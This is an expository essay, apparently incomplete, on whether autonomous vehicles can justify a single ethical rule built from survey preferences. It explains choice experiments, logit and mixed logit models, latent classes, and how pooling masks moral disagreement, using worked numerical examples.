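# Moral disagreement and the case for a single aggregated ethical rule in autonomous vehicles

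## The question, and how moral weights are read from choices

An autonomous vehicle is steered, accelerated and braked by a computer program instead of a human driver. The program continually compares possible paths, so it needs a ranking of their possible outcomes, such as a late arrival, a dented door, a broken leg or a death. Part of that ranking is moral because different paths endanger different people. Some researchers propose basing the moral part on public preferences. They ask people to choose between crash outcomes and estimate from the answers how much each consideration counts. They would then build the result into vehicles as an *aggregated rule*, a single rule for vehicle behaviour that combines many people's moral preferences. But the people they ask disagree with one another. Whether anyone can justify a single rule to all of them is partly a statistical question and partly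 a question of moral and political philosophy.

### Unavoidable collisions and everyday risk

Most public discussion concerns collisions the vehicle can no longer avoid. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, expect that these vehicles "will sometimes have to choose between two evils". Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives a typical case in which a child runs into the road just before a tunnel and the car cannot stop in time. The car can stay on course and probably kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. The case derives from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In its familiar form, a bystander can divert a tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one.

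Critics object that drivers almost never face such a choice, that real situations usually offer more than two options, and that nobody knows in advance who will die. Goodall accepts much of this but still finds the cases useful for testing a rule before anyone relies on it. For example, if a car follows the rule "always do what is safest overall" and cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, it will always hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair.

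The need for an ethical rule is harder to dismiss in everyday driving. A program has to set the car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle in front, and each setting puts someone at some risk. Motion planning therefore affects how risk falls on road users "at least implicitly or even explicitly", as *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) puts it. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) describes a car travelling between two other road users, such as another car on its left and a cyclist on its right, so that moving away from one means moving towards the other.

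A hypothetical example shows why this calls for a ranking. Suppose that each time the car passes between the two, it has a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the cyclist and a 3 in 10 million chance of hitting the other car. Driving slightly further to the right changes these chances to 2 and 1 in 10 million. In a billion passes, the number of cyclists hit rises from 100 to 200, while the number of cars hit falls from 300 to 100, so total collisions fall from 400 to 300. An engineer who counts only collisions will move the car to the right, but one who gives a collision with a cyclist more than twice the weight of a collision with a car will leave it where it was. No single pass looks like a dilemma, but the chosen position determines who gets hurt across a whole fleet. Krügel and Uhl call situations seen this way "statistical trolleys".

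Risk analysts handle such comparisons by multiplying the magnitude of each bad event by its probability. Goodall illustrates this with a Google patent in which a car waits behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and the program has to work out whether a better view from the left lane is worth the danger of moving there. The patent's example assigns a magnitude of 20,000 to a collision with an oncoming vehicle and 100,000 to a collision with a pedestrian. At a probability of 0.01 per cent, the oncoming vehicle adds 2 to the penalty for moving; at 0.001 per cent, the pedestrian adds 1. Programmers can get the probabilities from sensors and crash records, but they cannot use those data to establish that hitting a pedestrian counts five times as much as hitting an oncoming vehicle. Goodall suggests that they could adjust the magnitudes "to reflect society's preferences".

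### The proposal to ask the public

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) turn a suggestion of this kind into a procedure. Their "ethical goal function" is a formula that scores each outcome the program predicts, and the vehicle takes the path with the best score. The weights in the formula come from experiments whose participants act as "moral representatives of society". Krügel and Uhl make a similar case for everyday risk, arguing that an algorithm that learns from the judgements of a representative sample could serve as "a tool for building aggregate consensus". They want to avoid leaving the distribution of risk to the explicit or implicit judgement of car manufacturers.

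Calling the result a consensus may overstate how much people agree. Goodall reports that survey respondents strongly disagree over how much risk a passenger should accept to protect pedestrians. Real differences between people in how much they care about each feature of a choice are called *preference heterogeneity*. A procedure designed to produce a single set of weights will do so whether these differences are small or large, so the weights alone do not show how many people would reject them.

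### A choice card

Researchers usually measure moral weights with a *discrete choice experiment*, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options whose features the researchers vary. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) traces the method to econometrics and marketing science. Someone who regularly takes a slow, cheap bus when she could take a fast, expensive taxi reveals something about what an hour is worth to her, and the same reasoning extends easily to moral choices.

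An *attribute* is a feature that varies between options, and each attribute has two or more levels. The invented card below has three attributes. The car cannot stop, and the respondent marks the outcome she finds more acceptable.

| Attribute | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to the victim | Death | Serious injury |
| Age of the victim | 70 | 8 |
| How the victim was crossing | Against a red light | On a green light |

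Neither outcome is better in every respect. A respondent who marks B accepts serious injury to a child who did nothing wrong, and saves the life of an older person who crossed on red. The researcher cannot tell from this answer whether she ignored age or considered it less important than the difference between injury and death, and so gives her a series of cards on which the levels change.

Gros and colleagues have people make choices rather than asking them directly how important age is, because people often struggle to articulate their preferences. A choice also makes them trade one concern against another, whereas on a rating scale they can mark everything as very important. The researchers concede that the choices are hypothetical, and that a respondent who faces a complicated card may fall back on a rule of thumb that has little to do with her considered view.

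### Utility and the logit formula

Analysts summarise how attractive an option is to the person choosing by a number that they call its *utility*. Random utility theory splits this number into a part that the analyst can describe and a part that the analyst cannot:

U = V + ε

Here V is a weighted sum of the attributes and ε is a random term. For the invented card,

V = β₁ × death + β₂ × child + β₃ × lawful crossing

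where each feature equals 1 if the outcome has it and 0 if it does not. The βs are *moral weights*: numbers that express how strongly each attribute sways choices. Suppose that death, as against serious injury, has a weight of −1.6, that a child as victim, as against a 70-year-old, has −0.7, and that lawful crossing has −0.5. The minus signs mean that each feature makes an outcome less acceptable. Outcome A then has V_A = −1.6, and outcome B has V_B = −0.7 − 0.5 = −1.2.

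If V were the whole of utility, everyone would choose B every time, but people's choices vary. Koppelman and Bhat (2006), in *Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, a textbook on how travellers choose between car, bus and train, explain why analysts need the random term. The person choosing may misperceive the options. The analyst may measure the attributes badly or misunderstand how people evaluate them, and will rarely know the particular circumstances of a decision. On the crash card, one respondent may picture her own father crossing the road, and another may have misread the colour of the light. The term ε represents the analyst's ignorance of all these influences, and including it does not assume that people choose at random.

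A respondent chooses A when V_A + ε_A is greater than V_B + ε_B, in other words when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than V_A − V_B. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random terms. The *logit* model assumes that they are independent and follow the same extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, a bell-like curve close to the normal one. The difference between two such terms follows a logistic distribution, as Bierlaire, in *Binary choice*, sets out, and the probability of choosing A becomes

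P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. On the card V_A − V_B is −0.4. Since exp(0.4) is about 1.49, P(A) = 1/2.49, or 0.40. The model predicts that 40 per cent of answers will favour A and 60 per cent B. Train (2012), in *Logit*, puts the model's popularity down to exactly this convenience: the formula needs no simulation, and a reader can interpret it directly.

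The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding 10 to both leaves P(A) at 0.40. Utility has no natural zero, so the analyst picks a baseline level for each attribute (here serious injury, age 70 and crossing on red) and gives it a weight of zero. An attribute with the same level in both outcomes also cancels out, so the analyst would learn nothing about the weight of age from a card on which both possible victims are children.

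Doubling all three weights, however, changes the difference to −0.8 and lowers P(A) to 0.31, even though the ratios between the weights stay the same. Large weights can therefore come from people who care strongly or from people who answer consistently, and the formula offers no way to separate the two.

A weighted sum also makes the moral assumption that enough of one attribute can make up for a shortfall in another. Koppelman and Bhat call such a decision process compensatory. Someone who believes that no difference in age or blame could ever outweigh a life does not reason this way, and the analyst can imitate her choices only by making the weight on death very large.

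### Finding the weights

The weights so far are invented. Researchers have to estimate them from people's answers, usually by *maximum likelihood*, in which software searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose ten people see the card and four choose A. The probability of exactly their answers would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, if P(A) were 0.5, and about 0.00042 if P(A) were 0.2. It is highest when P(A) is 0.4, at 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 0.00119. The estimate of V_A − V_B is therefore the difference that makes P(A) equal to 0.4, which is about −0.4.

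This single difference does not determine three weights. Weights of −0.9 for death, −0.3 for a child and −0.2 for lawful crossing also give −0.4, and they fit the ten answers just as well. The two sets of weights can be distinguished with a card on which only age differs: both victims die and both cross on green, with the child in outcome A and the 70-year-old in outcome B. Under the original weights, 33 per cent of people would be expected to choose A, compared with 43 per cent under the rival weights. Researchers therefore vary the cards deliberately, and the software looks for the weights that best fit all the answers together.

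Maximum likelihood finds the weights that best fit the observed choices under the researcher's model. If that model assumes one set of weights for everybody, the method will find one set even if people disagree. A 40 per cent share for A may come from ten people who each have a 40 per cent chance of choosing A, or from four who are certain of A and six who are certain of B.

### Preference, combination and authority

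Choice modelling addresses the empirical question of what people prefer. Bierlaire tells his students in *Introduction to choice models* that the theory is descriptive (about how people behave) rather than normative (about how they should behave). Its answers can be wrong for the same reasons as other measurements: the sample may be too narrow, the cards may be unrealistic, the model may be too simple, or the same person may answer differently next month.

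Even perfect measurement of people's preferences would not settle how a legislator should combine them. On the invented card, 60 per cent of answers favour B and 40 per cent favour A. A vehicle that always takes the higher-scoring outcome would choose B every time. A lottery could instead choose A 40 per cent of the time. An analyst could also estimate weights for each person and average them, in which case a few people with very strong feelings might change the result.

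Another question is whether the combined rule has authority, meaning whether anyone has good reason to accept it, and in particular whether a legislator or manufacturer may impose it on those who chose otherwise. This includes whose preferences should count, and what should happen when a majority favours a distinction, such as one by age, that the law may forbid. Goodall describes a case with no dramatic crash, from a second patent, in which a car drives in the middle lane of a motorway between a large truck and a small car. To maximise net safety, the car would keep further from the truck and closer to the small car. Over millions of miles this would shift risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars "without anyone's consent". Even if a survey found that most people approve, the driver of the small car could still ask why their approval entitles anyone to put her in more danger.

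## What one set of weights for everyone hides

Researchers who estimate moral weights usually begin with a *pooled logit*, a multinomial logit model that fits one set of weights to everyone's choices together. ("Multinomial" means that a card may offer more than two options.) The estimate doesn't depend on who gave which answer. If a respondent consistently departs from the common weights, her departures end up in the random term ε, along with mistakes such as misreading a traffic light. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, describe the same practice in rankings of language models, where analysts fit a single logit to many users' votes and treat real differences in what users want as noise around a ranking that everyone supposedly shares.

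### Hesitation and disagreement

Suppose ten people each answer ten cards on which the two outcomes differ only in the victim's age. In a hesitant population, each person spares the younger person seven times and the older person three times. In a divided population, seven people always spare the younger person and three never do. Both populations spare the younger person in 70 of 100 answers.

With a single weight β for youth, the chance of sparing the younger victim is 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). Maximum likelihood sets this chance to the observed share of 0.7, which gives β = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Analysts judge the fit by the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all the observed answers. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. In this case the log-likelihood is 70 × ln 0.7 + 30 × ln 0.3 = −61.1. Both calculations use only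 the totals, 70 and 30, so the pooled logit gives identical results for the two populations.

| | Hesitant population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sparing the younger victim | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Pooled weight | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Log-likelihood of the pooled logit | −61.1 | −61.1 |
| Log-likelihood with a separate weight for each person | −61.1 | 0 |

The last row shows what an analyst gains by keeping track of who gave which answer. Separate weights for each person change nothing in the hesitant population, because each person's share is also 0.7, but in the divided population they let the model predict every answer with certainty. Chance does not plausibly explain the divided pattern. Someone with a 0.7 chance of sparing the younger victim would do so ten times running in fewer than 3 per cent of cases, and would spare the older victim ten times running about six times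 in a million.

If 100 people answer one card each, the analyst can't run this check. About 70 answers again favour the younger victim, and adding respondents would only make the 70 per cent estimate more precise. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. When each person makes only one comparison, the answers may not show which option has the highest average utility, however many people take part.

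Repeated answers solve the problem in principle, but each person's weight can still be hard to estimate. Someone who spares the younger victim ten times out of ten has an estimated weight of ln(10/0), which is infinite. Capping such estimates at a fixed value biases them. Aiyer and Shao show that when an analyst averages the capped values, halving the smallest gap in average utility she wants to detect can quadruple the repeats needed from each person. Their better methods correct the bias, and each halving then adds only a roughly constant number of repeats. The proofs assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, which is a strong assumption for a crash survey because a respondent who remembers a card may repeat her earlier answer just to be consistent.

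### A weight that describes nobody

The pooled weight can also differ from the average of the individual weights. Suppose that 70 per cent of a population have a weight of +2 for sparing the younger victim, and 30 per cent have a weight of −1, favouring the older one. The first group spares the younger victim 88 per cent of the time, and the second does so 27 per cent of the time. The overall share is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.27, or just under 70 per cent, which gives a pooled weight of 0.83. The mean of the individual weights is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. Nobody in the population has a weight of 0.83 or 1.1. Gölz and colleagues call the person whom a pooled model describes a "mythical user".

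The pooled weight is lower than the mean because the logit curve flattens towards its ends. Raising a weight from 0 to 2 lifts the chance of sparing the younger victim from 50 to 88 per cent, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 10 points. If the majority's weight in the example doubled to +4, the mean would rise from 1.1 to 2.5, but the pooled weight would rise only to 1.20. It could never exceed 1.27, however strongly the majority felt, because at most they would spare the younger victim every time.

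In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) derive a formula for this effect. When the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of the individual ones, in which people who answer decisively count for less than people whose answers vary. Aouad and colleagues also show that the pooled weight can have the opposite sign to the mean. In one version of their example, 70 per cent of people have a weight of +1 for an option and 30 per cent have a weight of −4. The mean is −0.5, but about 52 per cent of answers favour the option, so the pooled weight is +0.07. Replacing −4 with −100 would move the mean to −29.3 and leave the pooled weight slightly above zero. The mean is only one candidate for what a rule should follow, but an analyst who presents the pooled weight as the average preference has the wrong number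 and may recommend the wrong option.

If two groups of equal size give the victim's age weights of +2 and −2, the pooled weight is zero. A reader who sees that zero in a table of results will probably conclude that people do not care about age, although everyone in this population cares a good deal. The mean weight is also zero here, so a better estimate of the mean would not correct this mistake.

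*Heterogeneity in general practitioners’ preferences for quality improvement programs* (Ammi and Peyron, 2016) found a less extreme case among 303 French family doctors, who chose between schemes for improving preventive care. Ammi and Peyron fitted a mixed logit model, which lets weights differ between people. The average weight on having a nurse or another non-physician help with preventive work was 0.11, too small to distinguish from indifference. But the standard deviation was 0.91, and an estimated 60 to 62 per cent of the doctors wanted this help. On average, doctors disliked being paid for meeting performance targets, yet 22 to 24 per cent valued it. That share is roughly in line with the 30 per cent or so of French family doctors who had joined a national scheme of this type.

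### Scale

Weights also grow when people answer more consistently, and an additional number μ makes this explicit in the logit formula:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V_A − V_B)))

This μ is the *scale*, which measures how consistently a person chooses. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the random term as π²/(6μ²), so doubling μ cuts the variance to a quarter and choices follow V more closely. Because only the product of μ and the weights affects the probability, analysts fix μ at 1, and the weights they report are products of preference and consistency.

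The standard model also gives everyone the same μ, an assumption that EPFL's *Multinomial logit* states explicitly. But people differ in how carefully they read a survey. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a model that allows for this by multiplying a shared difference in scores by a consistency factor for each person. Suppose two respondents hold the same views, but one is tired. The attentive respondent answers as if death had a weight of −1.6 and a child victim −0.7, the values on the earlier card. If the tired respondent's scale is half as large, her answers will yield −0.8 and −0.35. An analyst who looked only at the weight for death might wrongly report that she cares half as much about death as the attentive respondent does.

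A better comparison is the ratio between the two weights, which is about 2.3 for both respondents because a change of scale multiplies every weight by the same positive number. For the same reason, a difference in scale cannot turn a preference for sparing the young into a preference for sparing the old. Opposite signs or different ratios point to preference heterogeneity, but uniformly larger or smaller weights could come from either preference heterogeneity or a difference in scale.

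*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* reports a choice experiment with 829 people in four countries on 11 principles for AI systems. Overall, respondents favoured privacy, fairness and transparency. But when the researchers grouped respondents by similar choices, the largest group, 47 per cent of the sample, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers call these people "ethically disengaged". Their near-zero weights could mean that they do not care, but respondents who clicked through the survey without paying attention would produce similar weights.

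Pooling causes the opposite confusion in the divided population of ten. Its members never change their minds, but their pooled weight of 0.85 is what an analyst would expect from ten people who all mildly favour the younger victim and often change their minds.

### A second way to swerve

Another property of the logit formula matters when a card has three options instead of the two considered so far. Suppose half the population firmly wants the car to swerve in a certain situation and half firmly wants it to stay on course. A pooled logit gives the two options equal utility and correctly predicts a 50–50 split. Now suppose the car could swerve left or right, with the same harm to the same kind of person. Those who wanted it to stay have no reason to change their minds, and those who wanted it to swerve will divide evenly between left and right. The true shares are 25 per cent for left, 25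 per cent for right and 50 per cent for staying. The pooled logit predicts a third for each, so its predicted support for swerving rises from a half to two thirds only because there are two ways to swerve.

The error follows from *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the property that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what other options are available. In a logit model, the ratio for swerving left and staying is exp(V_left − V_stay), which involves no other option, so a ratio of one to one stays the same when a third option is added. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* presents the best-known version of the problem, in which a traveller chooses between a car and two buses, one blue and one red, with identical service. Painting half the buses red should not reduce the number of people who drive, but in the model it does.

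Duplicate paths can distort the weights when researchers estimate them, even though adding one would not change the decision of a vehicle that always takes the path with the highest score. If 60 per cent of people want the car to swerve and 40 per cent want it to stay, the pooled weight for swerving is ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41 on cards with one way to swerve. On cards with two equivalent ways, the shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent, and the weight becomes ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29. A research team using the first kind of card would therefore get a vehicle that swerves, and a team using the second would get one that stays, even if both surveyed the same people with the same convictions.

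Letting weights differ between people fixes much of this, but not always all of it. If half the population has a weight of +2 for swerving and the other half −2, each person still follows a logit formula with fixed ratios, and the share for staying falls from 50 to 43 per cent when the second swerve is added. With weights of +5 and −5, it stays above 49 per cent. The remaining error comes from treating ε as independent for the two swerves, when a respondent who dreads losing control of the car would presumably dislike both. Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, used mixed logits to avoid the same restriction in forecasts for new kinds of car. Otherwise the forecasts would have assumed that a new car draws buyers from every existing model in proportion to its sales.

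### Fit and predictive accuracy

The model's predictive accuracy does not reveal these faults, because it predicts equally well in the hesitant and divided populations. A common measure of fit compares its log-likelihood with that of a model that treats every answer as a coin toss, here −69.3, and shows a 12 per cent improvement for both. Someone who always guessed "younger" would be right 70 per cent of the time in both. Nobody could do better for the hesitant population, but an analyst who knew who was answering could be right every time in the divided one. The match between predicted and observed totals is not evidence against the faults either, because maximum likelihood chooses the weight that produces it. Accuracy on new answers from the same population would also be about 70 per cent in either case.

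A forecast can get the total right even when the weights behind it are wrong. Daniel McFadden, the economist who developed the multinomial logit for travel forecasts, gives a real example in Access Magazine. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, his team predicted that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. But McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. His example is about errors in the weights generally, not differences between people's weights, but it applies to any claim that an accurate forecast shows its weights are right.

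Comparing different cards reveals more than overall fit does. In the earlier population, 70 per cent have a weight of +2 and 30 per cent a weight of −1. If these weights apply to each step from a 70-year-old to a 40-year-old to an 8-year-old, just under 70 per cent of answers on a one-step card spare the younger victim, or odds of 2.3 to 1. In a pooled logit, odds multiply along a chain, so the predicted odds of sparing the 8-year-old over the 70-year-old are 2.3 × 2.3, or 5.3 to 1. That is 84 per cent, but the true share in this population is 72 per cent. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives the general condition: a single set of scores can reproduce pairwise choices only if the odds for every pair equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one attached to each option.

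Because no single weight fits all three cards here, the estimate depends on which cards the researchers use. Cards with one step give a weight of 0.83. An equal mix of all three pairs gives 0.61, although nobody's preferences have changed.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, gave a formal test for misfits of this kind. The analyst first fits a pooled logit, then adds an artificial variable for each attribute whose weight may vary between people. The variable equals half the squared distance between an option's level of that attribute and the average level on the card. Options with a higher predicted probability of being chosen count more toward that average. If the added variables improve the fit by more than chance would explain, the weights probably differ between people.

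The test often misses real disagreement, so finding no difference doesn't show that people agree. In one simulation, 1,000 people chose among three options, and half of them had a weight of 1.5 on an attribute while the other half had −0.5. The two halves wanted opposite things, but the test detected a difference in only 8.2 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent or so in which it would wrongly detect one if everyone agreed. McFadden and Train comment that this kind of heterogeneity is hard to distinguish from added noise. In a second simulation, half the people cared only about one attribute and half only about another, and the test detected a difference in 39.8 per cent of runs.

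With real data the test can still be decisive. McFadden and Train applied it to a survey in which 4,654 people chose among vehicles running on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity, and it rejected a common set of weights. In a mixed logit for the same data, the weight on a vehicle's size had a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 7.5. Taken literally, and assuming a normal distribution, about 42 per cent of respondents preferred smaller vehicles, although the average respondent preferred larger ones. McFadden and Train warn against taking the estimate quite so literally, since spreads this wide probably also reflect similarities between vehicles that the survey did not record.

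### When pooling is harmless

According to Train's textbook, a pooled logit often captures average tastes reasonably well even when tastes vary at random, but this isn't guaranteed, and the formula doesn't show how tastes are distributed. In both of McFadden and Train's simulations, the pooled weights were close to the true averages. This happens because the logit curve is nearly straight around its middle. If the weights in the 70–30 population were +0.5 and −0.1 instead of +2 and −1, the pooled weight would be 0.316 and the mean 0.320. The gap becomes serious when some people feel strongly, as they probably do when the question is who should be killed.

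Pooling also causes little error when people differ only in scale. If everyone's weights are multiples of the same set, averaging them preserves the ratios, so under the conditions of Aouad and colleagues' formula the analyst still learns correctly how many times more death counts than the victim's age. A transport planner who wants only the total number of passengers, on routes like those already surveyed, may not need the distribution of tastes.

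Aouad and colleagues identify a more favourable case, in which individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their mean. The option that wins a majority of answers on any two-option card then also has the higher mean utility. Suppose half the population has a weight of +2.5 for sparing the younger victim and half has −1.5. The mean is +0.5, about 55 per cent of answers favour the younger victim, and the pooled weight is +0.21. A legislator who based a rule on the sign of that pooled weight would correctly follow the average preference, but could not tell from the estimate that half the population leans the other way.

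## Mixed logit against simpler models: how each works and what it costs

To tell disagreement from hesitation, an analyst has to let weights differ between people. Estimating each respondent's weights separately does this, but it overstates disagreement. Suppose everyone has the same 0.7 chance of sparing the younger victim, and everyone answers ten cards. By luck, about 12 per cent will spare the younger victim nine times, giving them an estimated weight of ln(9/1) = 2.2, and about 10 per cent will do so only five times, giving them an estimated weight of zero. An analyst who took these estimates at face value would report that some people care a great deal about age and others not at all.

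Mixed logit, latent class and hierarchical Bayesian models reduce this error by estimating how weights are distributed across the population and treating each respondent as a member of that population. These models require the analyst to make assumptions about the form disagreement takes, and they usually need more data than a pooled logit.

### How a mixed logit works

A *mixed logit* is a logit model in which weights vary between people according to an estimated distribution. The analyst first chooses the shape of the distribution, most often a normal curve. The software then estimates two numbers per weight instead of one, the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far people's weights typically are from the mean. If every standard deviation is zero, everyone has the same weights and the model is a pooled logit.

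Now take a single respondent. If the analyst knew her weights, β, she could work out the probability of each answer with the ordinary logit formula and multiply the results to get the probability of the whole sequence. Since she doesn't know β, she averages this product over all the values β could have, counting common values more heavily than rare ones:

L = ∫ P₁(β) × P₂(β) × … × P_T(β) × f(β) dβ

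P₁(β) is the probability of the respondent's first answer if her weights are β, T is the number of cards, f(β) is the height of the distribution at β, and the integral sign ∫ stands for averaging over a continuous range. The same β applies to all of a person's answers, so the model assumes that her moral weights stay fixed throughout the survey. SAS's *Mixed Logit Model* explains that the model is called "mixed" because the result is a mixture of logit probabilities.

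This integral has no exact formula, so analysts approximate it, often by the random simulation that Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 2 Session 2 B Mixed Logit* (2025) teaches. The computer draws many values of β from the distribution, calculates the probability of the answers for each, and averages the results. Suppose a respondent spares the younger victim on three cards that differ only in age, and the computer draws five weights from a normal curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

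| Weight drawn | Chance of sparing the younger victim once | Chance of doing so three times | Share of the column to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.42 | |

The simulated probability of her three answers is 0.42. Treating the answers as independent would give 0.67³, or 0.30. The mixed logit gives a higher figure because someone who spares the younger victim once probably has a positive weight and will do it again. The software makes this calculation for every respondent, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, and adjusts the mean and standard deviation until the total is as high as possible. Five draws are far too few in practice. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025), a study of travel and vaccine choices,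 used 5,000 for each person.

The last column of the table can be used to estimate an individual's weight. By Bayes' theorem, each drawn weight gets a share in proportion to how well it predicts her answers. Averaging the five weights with these shares gives 2.1, compared with 1 for the population, and her chance of sparing the younger victim on a fourth card rises from 0.67 to 0.85. For someone who spared the older victim three times, the same calculation gives a weight of −0.7 and a chance of 0.34. If each respondent's weight were estimated separately, both weights would be infinite. The population distribution keeps the estimates finite by drawing them towards the group, most strongly for people who have answered few cards.

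### The shape of the distribution

A normal curve extends without limit in both directions, so it always puts some people on each side of zero. If the weight on death has a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 1, the curve implies that 5.5 per cent of people would rather the victim died than suffered a serious injury. This figure follows from the shape of the curve and could appear even if every respondent preferred the injury.

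For an attribute such as age, however, people's weights may really have opposite signs, and the analyst has to decide whether an estimated minority exists or results only from the assumed normal curve. Ammi and Peyron faced this problem in their survey of French family doctors. In one of their mixed logits, 14 per cent of the doctors placed no value on being paid more for preventive work. Ammi and Peyron suggest that some doctors have motives other than money, but a normal curve with a wide enough spread would have produced such a group anyway. Their latent class model, which assumes no normal curve, also contained a group of doctors with a negative weight on pay, so the minority is probably not just a by-product of the curve.

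Analysts can rule out the wrong sign by using a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the weight follows a normal curve and the weight can't cross zero. But the distribution has a long tail. If the size of the weight on death has a median of 1.6 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, one person in a hundred has a weight above 16, and the mean rises to 2.6. Ammi and Peyron avoided the lognormal distribution for this reason. It would also be a poor choice for a contested attribute, because it would assume that nobody has the opposite preference.

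Neither curve can show a population split into two opposed groups. If half the population has a weight of +2 for sparing the younger victim and half has −2, a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 38 per cent of people between −1 and +1, where there is nobody. Hess and van Cranenburgh tried a more flexible distribution that can take almost any shape. It fitted better than the standard curves in both datasets, but it needed 48 more parameters in one and 66 more in the other, and by the criterion they used to penalise extra parameters, the better fit did not justify them.

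### Correlated weights and the parameter count

In its simplest form, a mixed logit treats weights as independent, so how much someone cares about age doesn't help predict how much they care about lawful crossing. This assumption can lead to a wrong estimate of how many people would reject a rule. Suppose 30 per cent of people oppose favouring the young and 30 per cent oppose favouring pedestrians who cross lawfully. If the two views are independent, 9 per cent of people oppose both, but if the same people hold them, 30 per cent do. A model with correlated weights can distinguish these cases, but it needs one extra parameter for every pair of weights.

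Allowing the weights in a mixed logit to correlate adds one parameter for each pair of weights, and the number of pairs grows quickly as weights are added. The Utrecht crash experiment, which the next section describes, had 14 weights and 87 respondents. A pooled logit needs 14 parameters. A mixed logit with independent normal distributions needs 28, a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Full correlation adds 14 × 13 / 2 = 91, for a total of 119.

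| Model with 14 weights | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 14 |
| Mixed logit, two weights vary independently | 16 |
| Mixed logit, all weights vary independently | 28 |
| Latent class model, two classes | 29 |
| Latent class model, three classes | 44 |
| Mixed logit, all weights vary and correlate | 119 |

Full correlation would thus mean more parameters than people. Giving everyone more cards would help only to a limited extent, because the correlations describe differences between people and the sample would still contain only 87 of them. Even if the researchers knew each respondent's 14 weights exactly, the measured correlation between two unrelated weights would fall anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.21 in 95 per cent of such samples. If all 91 pairs were unrelated, four or five would probably fall outside this range and look like real correlations. The actual uncertainty is much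 greater, because researchers must infer the weights from a small number of answers.

### Latent classes

A *latent class model* sorts people, by probability, into a few groups, each with its own weights. The analyst chooses the number of classes, and the software estimates their sizes and weights. The integral becomes a sum:

L = Σ π_q × P₁(β_q) × P₂(β_q) × … × P_T(β_q)

where π_q is the share of people in class q and β_q is that class's set of weights. This requires no random draws. The classes are "latent" because nobody observes them directly; the analyst infers them from the answers.

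In the previous section's population, 70 per cent of people have a weight of +2 for youth and 30 per cent have −1. Before a respondent answers, the analyst gives her a 70 per cent chance of belonging to the larger class. If she spares the younger victim once, this chance rises to 88 per cent, and after three such answers it reaches 99 per cent. The analyst can also let the chance of membership depend on characteristics such as the respondent's age or country.

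A latent class model assumes that people fall into distinct types and that everyone of a type has identical weights. It represents two opposed camps well but a smooth range of opinion badly, because it divides the range into groups with arbitrary boundaries. The software may also settle on a poor solution, depending on its starting values, so analysts usually run it several times. Researchers name the classes after looking at the weights, and a vivid name can make a statistical grouping seem like a real community.

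Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, used latent classes to study a moral choice that people were facing at the time. In April 2020 they gave Dutch adults nine choices, each between two policies for relaxing the lockdown. Each policy had seven attributes, including deaths, lasting injuries, children falling behind at school, lost household income and a one-off tax. To avoid one death, the average citizen would accept a lasting and substantial loss of income for 77 households, or a lasting setback at school for 18 children.

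Chorus and colleagues estimated the weights separately for each class to find out how far people differed from these averages. They also gave each class a separate penalty for any policy that combined more deaths with lower taxes than its alternative, to measure whether people regard trading lives for money as taboo. A substantial share of the sample were averse to this trade, although most people were willing to weigh deaths against other harms. Older people, who were at greater risk from the virus, were relatively reluctant to impose economic and educational losses on the young to prevent deaths.

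No model can be used to measure disagreement about something the cards leave out. In a draft of the experiment, Chorus and colleagues separated deaths by age group, but dropped the distinction after officials said it was irrelevant to their decisions. We therefore can't tell from the final data how much the Dutch disagreed about the weight to give the age of those who died.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

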